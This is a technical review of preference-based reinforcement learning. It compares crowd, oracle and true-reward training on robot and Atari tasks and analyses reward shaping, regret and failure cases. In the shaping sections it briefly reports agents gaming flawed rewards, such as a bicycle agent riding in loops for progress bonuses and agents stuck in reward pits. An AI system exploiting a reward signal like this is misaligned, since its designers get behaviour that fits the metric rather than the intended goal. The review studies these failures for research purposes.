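Asking many people the same question can reduce the effect of individual mistakes. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people about each pair of clips and used the majority answer. In total, 2,033 participants in 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers. The tasks were to make a simulated two-legged robot stand, walk and run, and the instructions for walking came from the 2017 paper.

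The agent first spent 10,000 steps exploring without a task. Ten rounds of labelling followed, 20,000 steps apart. In each round the crowd saw 200 pairs, and the researchers threw out those where most people could not tell which was better (never more than 27). They then gave the reward model 100 of the rest, drawn at random, for a total of 1,000 labelled pairs per agent. The last round came at step 190,000, and training continued to step 500,000. For comparison, the researchers trained agents on oracle labels and on the true reward, with ten random seeds for each.

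Each score below is a fraction of the baseline's score over the same period. The first-round scores are for agents that trained for 20,000 steps on one round of labels, and the others cover the period from the last round of labels to the end of training.

| Task | First round, crowd | First round, oracle | After last round, crowd | After last round, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
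| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The crowd did better at the start and worse at the end. In between there was almost nothing to choose: over the first 190,000 steps as a whole, the two kinds of agent were within 0.02 of each other on every task. (A first-round score of 1.01 for running does not mean that the robot could run. The baseline had barely started learning either.)

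The first round gives the cleanest comparison, because no agent had learned anything about a task yet and the crowd and the program judged the same clips. They agreed on 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and 58% for running. So the crowd's labels produced better agents even though they often disagreed with the formula used to grade those agents.

Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to ties. The crowd declared many ties, but the oracle never did, so it picked a winner even when both robots were flailing. The strict oracle in Lee and colleagues' tests had the same weakness.

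To explain the poor finish, they suggested that comparisons get harder for people as the agent approaches the target behaviour. Suppose an early pair shows one robot upright and another on its back, with reward totals that differ by 3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person picks the better clip about 95% of the time. A late pair might show two upright robots, one with a slightly straighter back, with totals that differ by 0.2. The person then picks the better clip only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The oracle is right every time in both cases. An agent that is already good can improve only through small differences like these, so people's labels become less informative as it improves.

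The argument that the late pairs were closer calls is plausible, but the data only partly support it. Closer calls should have made people agree with each other less, but they agreed more. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Elsewhere in the paper, Metcalf and colleagues themselves interpret this rise as a sign that choosing was becoming easier. Standing fits the argument least well, because it had both high agreement in the later rounds and the largest final gap. The crowd's agreement with the oracle fell in the last two rounds for walking, but rose slightly for the other two tasks.

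People may instead have shared a preference for something that the true reward does not count. One hint of this is that the crowd's robot in the walking task ended up running, with both feet off the ground. The gap also opened after labelling had stopped. Nobody could correct either reward model for the remaining 310,000 steps, so a small flaw in the crowd's version would have had plenty of time to make the training worse. The experiment does not show which of these explanations is right.

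Christiano and colleagues suspected that disagreement between contractors was hurting their results. One remedy would be to keep only the pairs on which people agree, but Metcalf and colleagues' test of this with the first round's labels casts doubt on it. For walking, the 100 pairs with the most agreement led to a score of 0.56, compared with 0.87 for 100 random pairs and 0.49 for the 100 with the least agreement. The order was the same for standing, and for running the pairs with the most agreement did only slightly better than random ones. Perhaps the pairs that everyone agrees on are mostly obvious ones, from which a reward model learns little.

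### Comparisons on recorded behaviour

In many recent comparisons, the agent trains offline, learning only from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour instead of acting in its environment. Researchers can then collect human labels once and reuse them with any number of methods.

For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) hired about 100 people with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. The researchers showed these workers five worked examples per task and checked their answers against a small set of expert labels, discarding answers that fell below an accuracy threshold. In a trial on a driving task, this brought the workers' agreement with the experts to 98%. The experts were the researchers, so the workers' labels partly reflect the researchers' view of good behaviour.

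Yuan and colleagues collected 2,000 labels per game for five Atari games, and in all five, agents trained on the crowd's labels outscored agents trained on the oracle's. The margins were tiny in Boxing, Enduro and Pong, so the evidence comes mainly from Q\*bert (11,302 against 8,171) and especially Breakout, where agents scored 33.5 with the crowd's labels, 3.0 with the oracle's and 79.9 with the true reward. In three driving scenarios, the average success rate was 71% with the crowd's labels, 63% with the oracle's and 70% with a hand-designed reward that combined eight factors. Yuan and colleagues suggested that the oracle's labels were worse because they don't take into account anything outside the clip.

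The Breakout result is the opposite of the 2018 result. Worked examples, filtering and the offline setting may all have helped. The offline algorithm keeps the agent close to the recorded play, which leaves it less room to discover tricks such as dropping the ball for an easy hit.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) reported an average score of 78.6 with labels from a program (oracle labels) and 75.5 with labels from people, over seven sets of recorded robot behaviour with five runs on each. The whole gap comes from two sets of walking data, where switching from oracle to human labels lowered the score from 66.3 to 59.4 on one and from 108.1 to 90.8 on the other. On the other five sets, human labels gave higher scores by a fraction of a point on average.

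These figures are weaker evidence about human labelling than they look. Each agent's reward model started from only 10 labelled pairs. A program then labelled thousands more by matching them to those 10, using a network trained on videos of human activity, so nearly all the labels in both conditions came from a machine. The human labels for walking and hopping came from a collection published in 2023. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) describes its labellers as domain experts who worked to set criteria. Four people without a robotics background labelled the robot-arm tasks. The comparison also leaves out a hopping dataset on which oracle labels had failed with every method, even in large numbers. Luu and colleagues had used human labels for that dataset from the start.

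Another of their experiments shows a more general weakness of offline tests. They trained agents with every reward set to zero, and these agents scored 100.7 on the same walking data where agents trained with human labels had scored 90.8. Half of that data came from an expert, and an offline algorithm that stays close to the data will produce good walking whatever the reward. On data like this, equal scores with human and oracle labels may mean only that the labels had little effect.

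The same doubt applies to a finding from Yang and colleagues. They checked the 2023 human labels for a task in which a simulated hand handles a pen, and found that the labels contradicted the true reward in 60% of pairs in one dataset and 55% in the other. Random labels would contradict it about 50% of the time, and with only 100 pairs in each dataset, neither figure is far from what chance would produce. Yet agents trained on these labels scored 70 and 89, on a scale where 100 is an expert's performance. Yang and colleagues treated the contradictions as noise that held their method back. But on these tasks their training also rewarded the agent for imitating the recorded behaviour, so the labels may have done little to raise or lower the scores.

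### When is an oracle a fair stand-in?

Metcalf and colleagues concluded that researchers can rely on oracles to develop methods and test which components help, at least until the agent gets close to the target behaviour. For this to work, the method that does better with an oracle must also do better with people. They could not check whether it does, because they trained only one method for learning from preferences.

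The tables in *Uni-RLHF* allow a rough check. Yuan and colleagues paired three offline learning algorithms with two designs of reward model, a simple network and a transformer, which takes earlier steps into account. On the simulated walking, hopping and running tasks, two of the algorithms each did better with the same design whether the labels came from an oracle or the crowd. With the third, TD3BC, the simple network led by 75 to 63 on oracle labels, but the transformer led by 72 to 52 on the crowd's labels. A researcher who had tested TD3BC only with an oracle would have picked the wrong design for people's labels. There were only three runs per setting, but the reversal is large.

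A common compromise is to add errors to the oracle's labels. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes scripted labellers that alter 16% or 28% of the labels, following a scheme from Lee and colleagues. Those rates are well above the 5% to 10% error rate in the 2018 Atari labels and closer to the 25% to 42% of first-round pairs on which Metcalf's crowd and oracle differed. But added errors cannot imitate a labeller who judges by different criteria, and such differences were the larger problem in Breakout and Pong. The 2026 paper partly addresses this by simulating several users who weigh the features of a behaviour differently.

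Small tests with real people do not always answer this question either. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers answered 400 queries about a robot arm opening a window. The method worked with their labels, but the researchers asked them to avoid ties and displayed each clip's total reward above it as a reference. A volunteer who chose the clip with the higher total would have given the same label as the program.

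An oracle is therefore a reasonable substitute for people when finding faults in a method or seeing how performance changes with the number of labels, as long as people can see what the true reward measures and would weigh it the same way. "Move to the right" nearly meets that condition, but playing Breakout did not in 2018, even though the game has an official score. An oracle is a poor basis for predicting how good the finished agent will be or how many human labels a task will need. On the 2017 robot tasks alone, the predicted number of labels could have been wrong by a factor of two.

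## Why did learned rewards sometimes beat the true reward?

Christiano and colleagues aimed only for agents that never saw the true reward to do nearly as well as the baseline agents, which were trained on it. But in Enduro the agent trained on human labels outscored the baseline, and on the robot tasks agents trained on 1,400 oracle labels did slightly better than the baseline. On Ant, training on human labels worked better than training on oracle labels, although the researchers do not compare that result with the baseline in their discussion. They explained all three results by shaping, meaning that the learned reward gave the agent more help on the way to the goal. In its post, OpenAI credited people, writing that "the human shapes the reward better than whoever wrote the environment's reward".

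Shaping is a convincing explanation for Enduro. On Ant, the researchers shaped the reward themselves through the instructions they wrote for the contractors. No person was involved in the oracle runs, and the cause of the advantage there is still unclear.

### Credit for getting closer

A2C gets stuck in the racing game Enduro because an untrained agent almost never passes another car by chance. Christiano and colleagues observed that the people labelling clips tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, which gave the agent something to learn from before it first passed one.

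Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the next car is 20 lengths ahead and the agent can catch it only by accelerating for 20 steps in a row. Overtaking it earns one point. An untrained agent that accelerates at random half the time will succeed about once in a million attempts (0.5 to the power of 20). Until then all its rewards are zero, so the algorithm cannot distinguish good actions from bad ones.

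Suppose there are two clips from this stage. In one, the agent's car closes the gap from 20 lengths to 12. In the other, it drives slowly along the edge of the road. Neither clip contains a point, so the oracle rates them equal, but a contractor picks the first. After enough answers like this, the reward model predicts a positive reward for closing a gap, and the agent gets useful feedback as soon as it starts to accelerate.

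The contractors' instructions for Enduro mentioned only passing cars and not getting passed, so the partial credit was their own idea. It also went somewhat beyond the general rule to judge only what happens in the clip, since a smaller gap matters mainly for what is likely to happen next.

(Enduro's score rises with speed, but presumably only for a car fast enough to keep overtaking, because agents that never learn to race finish with zero.)

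### When is shaping safe?

Extra reward can speed up learning, but it can also teach the agent the wrong thing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when the best policy stays the same. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any measure of how promising the state is. Then add this bonus whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′:

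$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, which was 0.99 in the Atari runs. Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form never changes which policy is best, whatever potential one chooses. The reason is that the bonuses cancel when they add up over time:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The sum adds each state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves, so only the starting state's potential remains. Because that amount is the same for every policy, it cannot change how the policies rank.

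In the Enduro example, let the potential be minus the gap divided by 20, so that it rises from −1 towards 0 as the agent catches up. The rewards below omit discounting for simplicity.

| What happens in one step | Game score | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap closes from 20 lengths to 19 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Gap widens from 19 lengths to 20 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Agent closes the last length and overtakes; next car is 20 lengths ahead | +1 | −0.95 | +0.05 |

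Each accelerating step now earns 0.05, so 20 of them still earn one point, but the agent receives it gradually instead of all at the end. Closing a gap and dropping back again earns nothing.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any change to the rewards that does not have this form, other than multiplying them all by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer can rule that out only by knowing more about the environment.

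A common mistake is to reward movement towards a goal without penalising movement away from it. Suppose a robot standing five steps from a door earns 1 for each step towards it, nothing for stepping away, and 10 for going through, which ends the task. Going straight through earns at most 15, but stepping back and forth forever earns about 50, even with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to bonuses that lacked the potential-based form. In one case, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle collected a bonus for progress towards its goal by riding in a loop.

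A learned reward has no such guarantee. Training fits the reward model to the labels, and nothing in the loss makes the difference between the learned and true rewards potential-based. If contractors like clips of progress more than they dislike clips of retreat, the model may well reward an agent for going back and forth.

In Enduro there is always another car ahead, so an agent has to keep overtaking to close as many gaps as possible. The shaped reward and the game score therefore favour much the same driving, even if the contractors' partial credit did not follow the formula.

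### Did Enduro need human help?

The 2017 result shows that human labels got A2C past a point where it was stuck. Other algorithms got past that point without people.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which appeared a month after the preference paper, introduced PPO, another policy gradient method. It reports results for agents trained directly on the game score for 40 million frames, or 10 million time steps. In Enduro, PPO scored 758.3, while A2C and ACER, a relative of A2C that also reuses stored experience, both scored 0.0. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, PPO scored 32.5 and the other two again scored 0.0. A2C did better than PPO in BeamRider, however, scoring 3,032 to PPO's 1,590. The human-preference runs lasted 50 million time steps, so PPO learned to race in Enduro from an unshaped reward with a fifth as much experience.

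DQN did better still. In the 2018 follow-up, it scored 1,400 to 1,600 in Enduro with oracle labels, which give no credit for partial progress. With expert demonstrations and the true reward, it scored 1,930.

One plausible reason is the way DQN explores. In Ibarz and colleagues' runs, the agent chose a random action on at most 10% of its steps and otherwise took the action it currently rated highest. If that action was the accelerator in the invented example above, the agent would accelerate 20 times in a row at least 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). Early in training, an A2C agent picks a new random action at almost every step, so it rarely repeats one action for long.

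In Enduro, human reward shaping made up for one algorithm's weak exploration. This is useful to a researcher who must use such an algorithm or has no score to train on, but it does not show that human labels captured the goal better than the game's score. A fairer test would compare human labels with the true reward under an algorithm that can learn Enduro from either.

The two companies' announcements made the results sound stronger than the paper did. In DeepMind's post, Leike and colleagues wrote that human feedback on Enduro eventually led to "superhuman results", and OpenAI's post mentioned "sometimes superhuman performance" without naming a game. The paper describes the Enduro results as comparable to those of DQN, an existing algorithm that learned from the score. Both descriptions can be true if DQN itself plays better than people, but they suggest very different achievements.

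How impressive a "superhuman" score is also depends on the human it is compared with. The expert game tester who supplied Ibarz and colleagues' demonstrations averaged 641 over five games of Enduro, with a best score of 803. PPO scored 758, above that average, without any human feedback. Ibarz and colleagues called the expert's performance relatively poor, and Enduro was the only game in which their trained agents were superhuman under every condition they tried.

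### Ant and the written instructions

On Ant, Christiano and colleagues credited the success of human labels to the instruction to put standing upright first and use speed only as a tie-breaker. The true reward, and therefore the oracle's labels, also included a bonus for staying upright. The researchers found this hand-written bonus less useful than the instruction but did not explain why. One possibility is that the instruction also helped a robot that had already fallen. A bonus for staying upright may give such a robot little to learn from until it is back on its feet, whereas the instruction favors a robot that raises its body a little over one that lies flat. This partial credit would matter most on the ground, where a clumsy agent could spend a lot of time because a fall no longer ended the episode.

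The instruction does not have the potential-based form. A robot that stands still and upright repeatedly wins comparisons against fallen ones. The tie-breaker keeps it moving, because once most clips show upright robots, contractors choose the faster one and the reward model learns to value speed as well. This works only because contractors kept labelling clips as the agent improved.

OpenAI's claim that a person can shape a reward better than whoever wrote the environment's formula fits Ant oddly, because the person who did the shaping was whichever researcher put "standing upright" at the top of the contractors' instructions. The contractors applied that rule. A program could have applied it too, because the simulator records the robot's height and orientation. Running an oracle programmed with the same instructions would have separated the effect of the rule from the effect of having people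 apply it, but Christiano and colleagues did not report such a run. Their evidence on Ant is a single run with human labels, in which a better description of the task led to a better agent.

This is an advantage of the method, but it is separate from human insight into the clips. The researchers could write "Prefer the robot that is standing up" in a few seconds, without deciding how many points standing was worth relative to speed. Someone writing a reward formula has to choose that number, and a bad choice can spoil the result.

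### An advantage with no people involved

The 1,400-label result is the hardest to explain because its labels came from an oracle, so partial credit from human labellers cannot be the cause. Christiano and colleagues tentatively suggested that the learned reward was slightly better shaped because it was positive for any behaviour usually followed by high reward.

A learned reward could beat the true reward even with a perfect oracle. Suppose the Hopper crouches and then leaps forward, and the oracle prefers that clip to one in which it stands still. The true reward comes from the leap, but the label applies to the whole clip. If crouches and leaps usually appear together, the reward model can fit the labels by assigning some reward to the crouch. The agent then earns reward for crouching, even before it has discovered the leap.

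This explanation has two problems. First, the reward formulas for the robot tasks already reward the agent at every step, mostly for speed and position, so the learned reward has little delay to make up for. Second, more labels should help the reward model distinguish the crouch from the leap, so the shaping should fade as labels accumulate, but the advantage over the baseline appeared with 1,400 labels and not with 700. The explanation could still be right if the extra labels removed other errors faster than they removed the helpful one, but nobody measured either rate.

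Reviewer 3 of Christiano and colleagues' NIPS paper did not accept the explanation that the learned reward was smoother. The reviewer argued that training on oracle labels should do strictly worse than training on the true reward, because the oracle derives its labels from pieces of that reward. They called the better results "highly unexpected" and asked for a more rigorous analysis.

The objection is right that the labels cannot contain more information about the task than the true reward, and that no agent can earn more than the best possible policy. But the baseline was a particular algorithm after limited training, and it may have been well short of that policy. As the Enduro example shows, an agent can learn faster when it receives the same point in smaller parts along the way, even though the parts add no information about what the point is awarded for. So the result is possible, though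 the reviewer's request for more analysis was still reasonable.

Possibly in response to this, Christiano and colleagues wrote in the conference version of the paper that the difference might also come from subtle changes in the relative scale of the rewards or from their use of entropy regularization (the entropy bonus). Both are differences in how the researchers trained the agents and are unrelated to preferences.

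The appendix describes how training on the reward model differed from training on the true reward. The researchers rescaled the predicted rewards to a standard deviation of 1 and added an entropy bonus of 0.01, or 0.001 for Swimmer. They described the bonus as an addition for learning from the reward model, which suggests that the baseline had none.

Either difference could plausibly produce a small gain. An agent that tries more varied actions may find a better way of walking, whatever reward it learns from. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but can change how well a given algorithm learns. Ibarz and colleagues, who chose their own reward scale by trial and error, later described deep reinforcement learning as very sensitive to it.

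A useful control would have been to train the baseline on the true reward with the same rescaling and entropy bonus as the learned-reward runs. If the advantage disappeared, shaping would not be needed to explain it. The paper's tests of individual components vary the queries, ensemble, label timing, clip length and reward model training, but do not include this control.

Later work on robots gives some reason to expect only small gains from shaping here. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares ordinary shaping with the potential-based kind on a humanoid robot. With potential-based bonuses, the robot learned only marginally faster, but the results depended much less on the size of the bonus. The 1,400-label advantage was also small, so shaping could still explain it. But shaping and reward scale are hard to separate on this kind of task, because the effect of an ordinary bonus depends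 heavily on its size.

In the 2018 follow-up, oracle labels beat the true reward in two games, Pong (19 against 11) and Private Eye (52,000 against 42,500). For Private Eye, Ibarz and colleagues automatically added labels ranking the expert's clips above the agent's early ones, and these extra labels clearly improved the score. They offered no explanation for Pong. The true-reward scores came from an earlier paper, so differences in training could again be responsible.

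### Do people judge reward or value?

Reviewer 1 had a different explanation for why learning from preferences sometimes beat the true reward. The reviewer suspected that people choose clips by "value, or something like it" and not strictly by reward, which would add a kind of shaping to the learned reward. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there on. A car right behind another one has earned nothing yet, but its position has a high value.

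This cannot explain the oracle's results, because the oracle is designed not to use value. It is a good guess for the results with human labels, and later research allows a partial test of it.

In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. When the outcome of each action is certain, the regret of a clip is

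$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\sum r + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

where V* is the value of a state under the best policy and Σr is the reward earned during the clip. People are more likely to prefer the clip with less regret.

In one of their examples, the agent loses 1 point with every step until it reaches its goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both earn −2, so an oracle that counts points rates them equally. But the steps towards the goal raise the value of the agent's position by 2, which makes the regret 0, while the steps away lower it by 2, which makes the regret 4. The logistic formula from the Bradley-Terry model turns this difference of 4 into a 98% chance that a person picks the first clip.

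The contractors' partial credit in Enduro looks much like this. Closing the gap earns no points but improves the position, so it reduces regret.

There is modest evidence that people generally judge this way. Knox and colleagues tested both models on the 1,812 comparisons from their delivery game. On answers the models had not seen, the average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for counting points and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, about 54% and about 57% for the person's actual answer. Among pairs with the same difference in points, people tended to prefer the clip in which the agent's position improved more (a rank correlation of at least 0.3). Regret therefore describes people's answers better than counting points does, but neither model predicts individual answers well.

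Unlike the people in that study, the 2017 contractors were told to judge only what they saw in the clip, which would push them towards counting events. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests whether training and the design of the labelling screen can make people judge by points earned, by regret or by the change in expected outcome. In one experiment, the screen showed people the calculated regret or points for each clip. If these methods work, how people judge clips depends partly on what the researchers ask them to do, as it apparently did on Ant.

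The 2017 algorithm assumed that people judge behavior by adding up rewards. If they judge by regret instead, the reward model learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The optimal advantage is the value of taking an action minus the value of taking the best one, so it is 0 for the best action in every state and negative for all others.

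Adding a potential-based bonus to the true reward, with V* as the potential, gives the optimal advantage. In 1999, Ng and colleagues identified V* as an especially good potential. The bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, and the agent no longer has to look ahead, because the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. So if people judged exactly by regret and the reward model learned this perfectly, Reviewer 1's guess would be correct and the shaping would be harmless.

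Knox and colleagues tested the effect on learning speed in 100 small grid worlds. They generated 100,000 error-free labels from regret, trained a model on them as if they reflected reward, and then trained a standard algorithm, Q-learning, on the result. Q-learning learned faster from this model than from the true reward, and fastest from the exact advantage. But a program generated all the labels, and 100,000 is a lot for a small grid. The experiment shows what would follow if people judged by regret, but it doesn't establish that the 2017 contractors judged that way.

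Errors in a learned approximation can undo the guarantee. Under the exact advantage, the rewards around any loop add up to 0 at most. A small error can push some loop's total slightly above 0, and the agent will then prefer to go round it forever, even in a task that is supposed to end. If every loop's total is below 0, the agent will try to end the task even when it should keep going. Using the learned advantage as a reward gave a different result from using it to choose actions directly in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those 75, the sign of the highest loop total correctly predicted which use would do better. The 2017 researchers avoided part of this problem by removing early endings from all their tasks. Knox and colleagues suggested that this practice may be common partly because the usual method does so badly without it.

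The 2018 follow-up allows another check on Reviewer 1's idea. If we ignore discounting, potential-based bonuses over a stretch of play add up to the final potential minus the starting potential. That difference usually stays small, while the game score keeps growing. This kind of shaping should therefore weaken the match between learned reward and score over 25 steps but have almost no effect on it over 1,000. Ibarz and colleagues found this pattern with human labels in Q\*bert and Hero. In Q\*bert, the learned reward did not distinguish between covering one tile and two in a short stretch, but it matched the score well over a long one. This is only weak support, because random errors would also average out over long stretches. In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, the models trained on human labels did not match the score, which suggests that whatever people had added there was not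 harmless shaping of this kind.

### Reward pits

In Montezuma's Revenge, human shaping hindered the agents because the contractors' preference for purposeful exploration produced "reward pits" in which agents got stuck. Shaping might have been expected to help most in games that are hard to explore, since a person can see which direction is promising long before the agent scores.

Ibarz and colleagues did not analyse in detail how a pit forms, but the door example suggests a mechanism. A contractor who sees the agent heading for a ladder picks that clip. The reward model learns to assign reward to approaching the ladder, and the agent can collect that reward repeatedly by turning back and approaching again. To prevent this, the labels would have to teach the model to penalise turning back as much as it rewards approaching. Nobody asked the contractors to balance their judgments this way,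 and it is hard to see how they could, since they were judging 1.7-second clips from different parts of the game.

The contractors' dislike of deaths also trapped the agent by making it passive. Suppose an untrained agent dies 95% of the time when it leaves a safe ledge, and the learned reward is −1 for dying and 1 for crossing safely. Leaving is worth −0.9 on average and staying is worth 0, so the agent stays. An expert might cross safely nearly every time, but the agent can't learn to do that if it never leaves the ledge.

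Ibarz and colleagues noted that MacGlashan and colleagues had already argued in 2017 that people are bad at shaping rewards. But Ibarz's group also thought implicit shaping was probably why human labels did better than the oracle's in BeamRider. If partial credit helps beginners most, we would also expect the crowd to lead the oracle early on, as it did in Metcalf and colleagues' robot tests.

Learned rewards seem to work well when visible progress within a second or two reliably leads to the goal, and poorly when it doesn't. In Enduro, a faster car overtakes more cars, and standing up is a useful start for a robot that has to walk. In Montezuma's Revenge, the right direction changes from moment to moment, and a short clip rarely shows whether the agent is making progress or just moving.

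Ibarz and colleagues got better guidance from expert demonstrations, which show the whole route. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents made no progress from preferences alone but scored about 3,000 with demonstrations and oracle labels. In Enduro, where the expert was weaker than the trained agents, the demonstrations lowered the score.

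## Where did the method fall short, and why?

The clearest failure in the 2017 Atari experiments was the Q\*bert agent trained on human labels, which never got past the first level. Agents trained on oracle labels also stayed below the baseline in Breakout and Space Invaders, and in Seaquest they roughly matched the baseline but still scored low. The causes varied by game and included the labels, the learning algorithm and changes the researchers had made to the games, but the Space Invaders result is still unexplained.

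### Did Q\*bert and Breakout "fail to work at all"?

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of blocks and clears the level by landing on every block to change its colour. Human labels didn't work here, and Christiano and colleagues guessed that this was because short clips of the game "can be confusing and difficult to evaluate".

Leike and colleagues were blunter in DeepMind's post, writing that in a couple of games "like Qbert and Breakout it failed to work at all". The paper, however, describes slow learning in Q\*bert that eventually came close to the baseline, and substantial improvement in Breakout.

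The two accounts of Q\*bert describe different runs. The post was discussing human feedback, and its verdict fits the run with human labels. The paper's milder description refers to the oracle runs, where 5,500 labels led to a score of about 13,000.

The post's account of Breakout is harder to reconcile with the paper. The paper's scores of 20, or 50 with enough labels, also come from oracle runs, but the paper doesn't list Breakout among the games where human labels did unusually badly. The post may describe a weak run trained on human labels, or it may describe a score of 20 harshly. An agent that scores 20 has learned something, since the expert tester who recorded demonstrations for the 2018 follow-up averaged 38 and scored 17 in the worst game.

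### Telling the causes apart

Ibarz and colleagues listed four causes of a low score: the reward model fits badly, the agent fails to maximise the learned reward, the labels are mistaken, or the people giving them want something other than a high score. These causes can be partly told apart.

The researchers checked the reward model's fit by comparing its loss with the lowest loss it could have reached. That minimum depends on the share of labels that are ties, because the best prediction for a tie still has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If 60% of the labels are ties, a perfect model has an average loss of about 0.42, so a high loss alone does not mean a bad fit.

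The table shows their description of the fit next to the agents' scores. The last column gives each score as a percentage of the same algorithm's score when trained on the true reward, with demonstrations in both cases. The table omits Pong, where the learned reward led to a higher score than the true reward did.

| Game | Loss compared with the lowest possible | Score compared with true reward |
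|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Fairly close | 79% |
| Breakout | Fairly close | 27% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Fairly close | 65% |
| Private Eye | Fairly close | 122% |
| Hero | 50% to 100% higher | 33% |
| Q\*bert | 50% to 100% higher | 64% |
| Seaquest | 50% to 100% higher | 4% |
| Enduro | More than four times as high | 62% |

The two columns show little relation between fit and score. Breakout had one of the better fits and one of the worst scores, while Enduro had the worst fit and a middling score. A reward model can fit its labels well and still guide the agent poorly, because the labels don't record how large a reward is or when in the clip it arrives.

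Ibarz and colleagues checked the learned reward more directly by plotting it against the game score. They took a trained agent and its reward model, stopped training both, and divided the agent's play into stretches of 25 steps (the length of one labelled clip) and 1,000 steps (just over a minute). Each dot on the plots represents one stretch, and the dots would form a straight line if the reward model were perfect.

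Using two lengths helps identify the kind of error. If the dots scatter over 25 steps but line up over 1,000, the model makes small errors that cancel out. If they scatter at both lengths, the model probably rewards something that the score doesn't count.

The plots cover only what the trained agent does, so they cannot show how the model would reward a behaviour that the agent never tries. The comparison between labellers favours the oracle, because Ibarz and colleagues plotted the oracle's most successful run, which used extra automatic labels from the demonstrations, against the only human run, which did not.

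An agent can score well even when its learned reward doesn't closely match the game score. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) describes agents that learned a reward from demonstrations ranked by quality. In Q\*bert, the learned reward predicted the score poorly for play better than the demonstrations, yet the agent scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best demonstration.

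### Q\*bert: one tile or two

The reward model trained on human labels did not distinguish between colouring one tile and colouring two over 25 steps, but it matched the score over 1,000 steps. Suppose the model gives 1.5 to any 25-step clip in which the agent colours one or two tiles. That is half a tile too high for one tile and half a tile too low for two, but over 40 clips (1,000 steps) these errors largely cancel.

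This supports the guess that people find Q\*bert clips hard to judge. It doesn't explain the 2017 failure, because the 2018 contractors watched clips of the same length, and Q\*bert was not among the three games where their labels did clearly worse than the oracle's. Yuan and colleagues later got higher Q\*bert scores from a crowd's labels than from an oracle's, although their agents learned from recorded play.

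The most likely reason for the different outcomes is that the 2018 agents started from demonstrations. The expert averaged 89,210 points in Q\*bert, so the agents had seen many levels completed before they received any labels. An agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 oracle labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

An agent learning from scratch may need the small distinctions that people missed. Once most of the blocks have changed colour, only a few hops still make progress, and a reward model that cannot recognise those hops gives the agent little reward for seeking out the last blocks. Nobody has tested this explanation.

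The contractors' instructions may have made things worse in two ways. First, they told contractors to avoid "can't tell" unless truly confused. A "can't tell" would have removed the pair from the data, whereas a hasty "tie" trains the reward model to value changing one block and changing two equally. Second, the instructions for Q*bert described falling off the pyramid or meeting an enemy as "very bad", but changing a block's colour as only "good". The game doesn't deduct points for a death, so contractors who followed this wording closely could have taught the agent to be too cautious, as happened in Montezuma's Revenge.

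The Q\*bert failure probably came from preference learning, since the same algorithm worked with oracle labels. But there was only one human run, and the evidence does not show whether the contractors misjudged the clips or valued survival too highly.

### Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders

Part of the shortfall in Pong probably came from having too few human labels, since agents improved significantly with more of them. If the only problem had been the 2018 contractors' preference for hitting the ball over scoring, more labels should have taught the agents the wrong goal more thoroughly.

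Better instructions might bring people's aims closer to the score. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained two groups of ten people to judge clips of a delivery game, one by points earned and the other by regret. Each group's answers fitted its intended rule better than an untrained group's did. Rewording the question worked less consistently. But rewards learned from the points group's labels led to comparatively poor behaviour, so labels that follow the intended rule don't guarantee a better agent.

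Breakout scores were low with oracle labels, so people's aims cannot explain those scores. Ibarz and colleagues found that the score depended greatly on whether the agent discovered tunnelling, which means breaking a channel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and clears blocks. The expert never did this, so the automatic labels favouring the expert's play lowered the score. The 27% in the table comes from runs that used those automatic labels.

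Some of the Breakout shortfall is due to the algorithm, because whether an agent happens to discover tunnelling depends on how it explores. A learned reward does not by itself keep scores low. In the 2019 work, the agent trained on ranked demonstrations scored 221 in Breakout, although the best demonstration scored only 32. It is only partly clear why the 2017 agents stopped at scores of 20 to 50.

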